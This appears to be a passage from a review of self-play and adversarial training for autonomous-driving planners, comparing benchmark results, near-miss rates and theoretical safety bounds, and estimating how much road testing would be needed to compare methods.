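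The scores alone are weaker evidence of overfitting than they seem. PDM-Closed never trained with the self-play cars, yet it also scored lower in replayed traffic than among them, by 29 percent, and the IDM planner scored 41 percent lower. Most planners apparently found it easier to drive among self-play cars, so only part of the drop can be due to overfitting.

The policy caused almost no collisions among its own copies at any tested stage of training, but its collision rate among IDM cars was about ten times as high and did not fall steadily over the $10^{11}$ steps. The gap was even larger for a version whose reward also included comfort and lane-keeping. More self-play of the same kind therefore did not teach the policy to handle this simple but unfamiliar traffic.

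The policy caused the most collisions in replayed traffic. Some of these may have happened because the replayed cars could not react, although the rules for assigning fault exclude the clearest cases, such as when the ego vehicle is keeping its lane and a car hits it from behind.

The cautious cars were the hardest traffic for all the other planners in the table. These cars hesitated and blocked the road, so a planner that also waited never reached its goal. Training against hostile drivers would not necessarily help a planner get past cautious ones.

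BehaviorBench has no traffic lights or stop signs, so it cannot detect failures like those of the Tartu policies, which did not follow the rules people use to decide who goes first.

### A smaller gap with varied drivers

In their CounterPlay work, Wei and colleagues tested a reward-conditioned policy on the same benchmark. In the interactive scenes, it scored 59.29 when the surrounding traffic was a mix of its own cautious, normal and aggressive versions, and 55.68 in replayed human traffic. The gap was less than four points, compared with 22 for the simple self-play policy.

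Practice with varied driving styles is a plausible reason. The richer reward is a less likely reason, because it widened the gap in collisions when Distelzweig and colleagues used it without varying the styles. But the policies differ in other ways too, including how they control the car. The reward-conditioned policy still had trouble with unfamiliar traffic, and its lowest score was 48.95, when driving among IDM cars.

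A billion more steps of ordinary self-play slightly lowered the policy's score in replayed interactive scenes, to 53.53, while the same amount of CounterPlay training raised it to 63.51. CounterPlay's advantage over more self-play was largest in log replay, at 10.0 points, followed by IDM and SMART traffic. It was smallest among cautious versions of the policy, at 5.7 points. Learning when to drive more assertively therefore helped most in traffic that the policy had not trained with.

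Wei and colleagues also tried adding a human anchor for the last billion steps, adapting the method of spiced self-play. The score in replayed interactive scenes stayed at 55.69. An anchor used throughout training might still help, because this one was added only after the policy had developed its behavior over 100 billion steps.

### Attackers and socially varied traffic

Zhang and colleagues had already found poor transfer between kinds of traffic in their 2023 work on socially adversarial traffic. They trained policies in six kinds of simulated traffic and tested them in four, at an intersection, a bottleneck, a merge and a roundabout. In each kind of test traffic, the policy trained in it did best.

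The policy trained against attacking vehicles transferred worst to ordinary human traffic, and the one trained with cars that misjudged its social preferences transferred best. Zhang and colleagues attributed the attack-trained policy's poor transfer to the strength of the attacks.

Their attackers were overwhelming. One policy got through the bottleneck in 91.2 percent of episodes among cooperative cars, 85.2 percent when those cars misjudged it, and only 2.4 percent among the attackers. The attack method came from Wachi, who had used one or two adversaries. Zhang and colleagues gave every surrounding car a random attitude towards the ego vehicle, from hostile to helpful, so about half were hostile.

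The result is good evidence against training in a crowd of strong attackers. It is weaker evidence against CAT and ADV-0, which each use a single attacker tied to a model of human driving and reduced crashes in replayed traffic. Zhang and colleagues tested in traffic made up of IDM cars and three kinds of learned drivers, with no human data.

### Dangerous scenes found in real recordings

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* tests ADV-0 on situations that were dangerous for real drivers. The researchers searched 500 WOMD segments that they had not used in training for four kinds of scene:

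- The recorded car came within 0.4 seconds of a collision.
- Two road users passed through the same spot less than a second apart.
- A driver braked harder than 4 m/s² or changed acceleration abruptly.
- Vehicles followed unusual paths.

The policies then drove these scenes in simulation, among cars that either replayed the recording or followed IDM and a lane-change rule. The table gives averages over the four kinds of scene. An episode counts as a near miss if the ego vehicle doesn't crash but comes within a second of a collision or within half a metre of another road user. "Emergency" is the share of time in which only braking harder than 6 m/s² would avoid a collision. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so lower values mean smoother driving.

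| Training | Near misses, replayed (%) | Near misses, reactive (%) | Emergency, replayed (%) | Emergency, reactive (%) | Mean jerk, replayed (m/s³) | Mean jerk, reactive (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 61.0 | 63.5 | 36.5 | 33.7 | 1.62 | 1.65 |
| CAT | 75.4 | 83.0 | 51.2 | 44.8 | 1.98 | 1.88 |
| Rule-based attacks | 68.8 | 74.5 | 52.1 | 48.8 | 2.20 | 2.13 |
| Recorded traffic only | 85.1 | 89.5 | 68.5 | 69.7 | 2.72 | 2.78 |

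All three kinds of adversarial training helped, and ADV-0 helped most. The results were similar in both kinds of traffic, so the gain is less likely to come from a quirk of log replay. The lower jerk suggests that the policy avoided danger by acting earlier rather than by swerving or braking harder.

The paper gives no crash rates for these scenes, so the test does not establish that ADV-0's policy crashed less in them, only that it had fewer near misses. A near miss excludes a crash, so a policy could have fewer near misses because it crashed more often. That probably does not explain ADV-0's result, because its policy also spent much less time in emergencies and crashed less in ordinary replayed scenes.

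The test set may also be very small. If the paper's shares for each kind of scene refer to the 500 segments, they correspond to about 37, 17, 16 and 26 scenes. The improved policy was still far from safe, since it spent about a third of the time in positions where only emergency braking could prevent a collision.

Choosing scenes that were dangerous for a human driver has another drawback, which is that different scenes may be dangerous for the policy. A policy that arrives at a junction two seconds later than the driver did may never meet the danger, and it may get into trouble in scenes that the driver found easy.

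### What ADV-0's guarantee assumes about real traffic

The ADV-0 paper's lower bound on real-world return is too loose to be useful at the divergence the paper reports. Even if the divergence were tiny, the bound would not guarantee performance on real roads, because the proof treats the traffic prior as real traffic.

The paper justifies this by noting that the prior learned from a large amount of recorded driving. If the two differ, the bound needs a further deduction of

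$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,V_{\max}\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\text{real traffic},\,\text{prior})$$

where $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the share of probability that one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. With $\gamma=0.99$ the fraction is 198. If the prior misplaces just half a percent of the probability, this term alone is about as large as the maximum value.

A second theorem, which the paper calls a safety certificate, limits the expected cost of safety violations in real traffic. The cost under attack increases by at most

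$$\frac{\gamma\sqrt2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,C_{\max}\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the largest cost in a single step. The fraction is now about 14,000. If a crash costs 1 and ends the episode, the expected cost can never exceed 1 anyway. For the theorem to guarantee anything better, the divergence would have to be below about five billionths. The evidence that ADV-0 helps outside its own attacks therefore comes from its experiments.

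### The cost in routine driving

A policy can improve in rare dangerous scenes while getting worse in the ordinary ones that make up most driving. Removing the solvability term from asymmetric self-play had this effect.

BehaviorBench shows a similar contrast between planners. In replayed interactive scenes, the simple self-play policy scored 37.07 against 20.68 for PDM-Closed, but in random scenes it scored 53.43 against 56.87. On Val14, a widely used nuPlan test of mostly basic driving, it scored 67.24 against 92.13. Its largest deficit was in comfort (39 against 95), but it also scored lower on avoiding collisions (91 against 98). GIGAFLOW's score of 93.8 in nuPlan's reactive traffic suggests that the simple reward and uniform drivers cause these faults, rather than self-play itself.

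Distelzweig and colleagues avoided most of this loss by combining the two planners. PDM-Closed drives until all of its 15 plans would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress. Then the self-play policy proposes several actions, and the system simulates each for one second before choosing one. The combination scored 92.49 on Val14. In replayed traffic, it scored 65.10 in random scenes and 52.37 in interactive ones, well above either planner alone.

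CounterPlay caused a small number of new failures. In Wei and colleagues' tests on random scenes across all eight kinds of traffic, the new policy failed in 2.8 percent of the runs that the original had completed, compared with 0.8 percent after further ordinary self-play. That is a loss of about two runs in every 100, but more than 12 in every 100 changed from timeouts to safe arrivals.

With ADV-0, route completion in replayed traffic rose along with safety. The paper does report a loss of speed in two imitation-trained planners after fine-tuning. Their plans incurred a larger penalty for departing from 10 metres per second, which the paper interprets as more conservative driving. But the plans also covered about 15 percent more distance, so the planners had not simply slowed down.

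Rowe and colleagues compared two versions of the same network on HUGSIM, the photorealistic benchmark, one trained by self-play and the other on human driving. The self-play version scored lower in easy scenes (67.4 against 73.3), much higher in medium scenes (51.9 against 34.6), and lower again in the most extreme scenes. Self-play therefore did not simply trade performance in easy scenes for performance in difficult ones.

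### Evidence from real vehicles and people

Some experiments replace part of the simulation with something real. Rowe and colleagues use real camera images, which tests whether a policy can recognise a road scene but not how people respond to its driving. They describe the transfer of earlier self-play policies to real-world driving as promising. The Harbin team tested GA2AD on a proving ground with a real car but virtual traffic.

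Letting people drive the other cars in a simulator could show whether they understand what the policy is about to do, give way to it or learn to push in front of it. But people may take more risks when nobody can get hurt, so their crash rates would be hard to interpret. Trautman's dining-hall trials are a useful precedent for testing among people.

Testing on real roads would remove these doubts, but crashes are so rare that comparing two training methods would require driving very long distances. Suppose a policy trained the ordinary way matches American drivers' rate of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, and co-training lowers that rate by 20 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level, researchers would have to drive about 290 million km with each policy.

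Changes in more frequent events can be detected with far less driving. If needless hard braking occurred once every 100 km, about 35,000 km with each policy would be enough to detect a 20 percent change. A modest road test could therefore show whether adversarial training makes a car over-cautious long before it could show whether the car crashes less.
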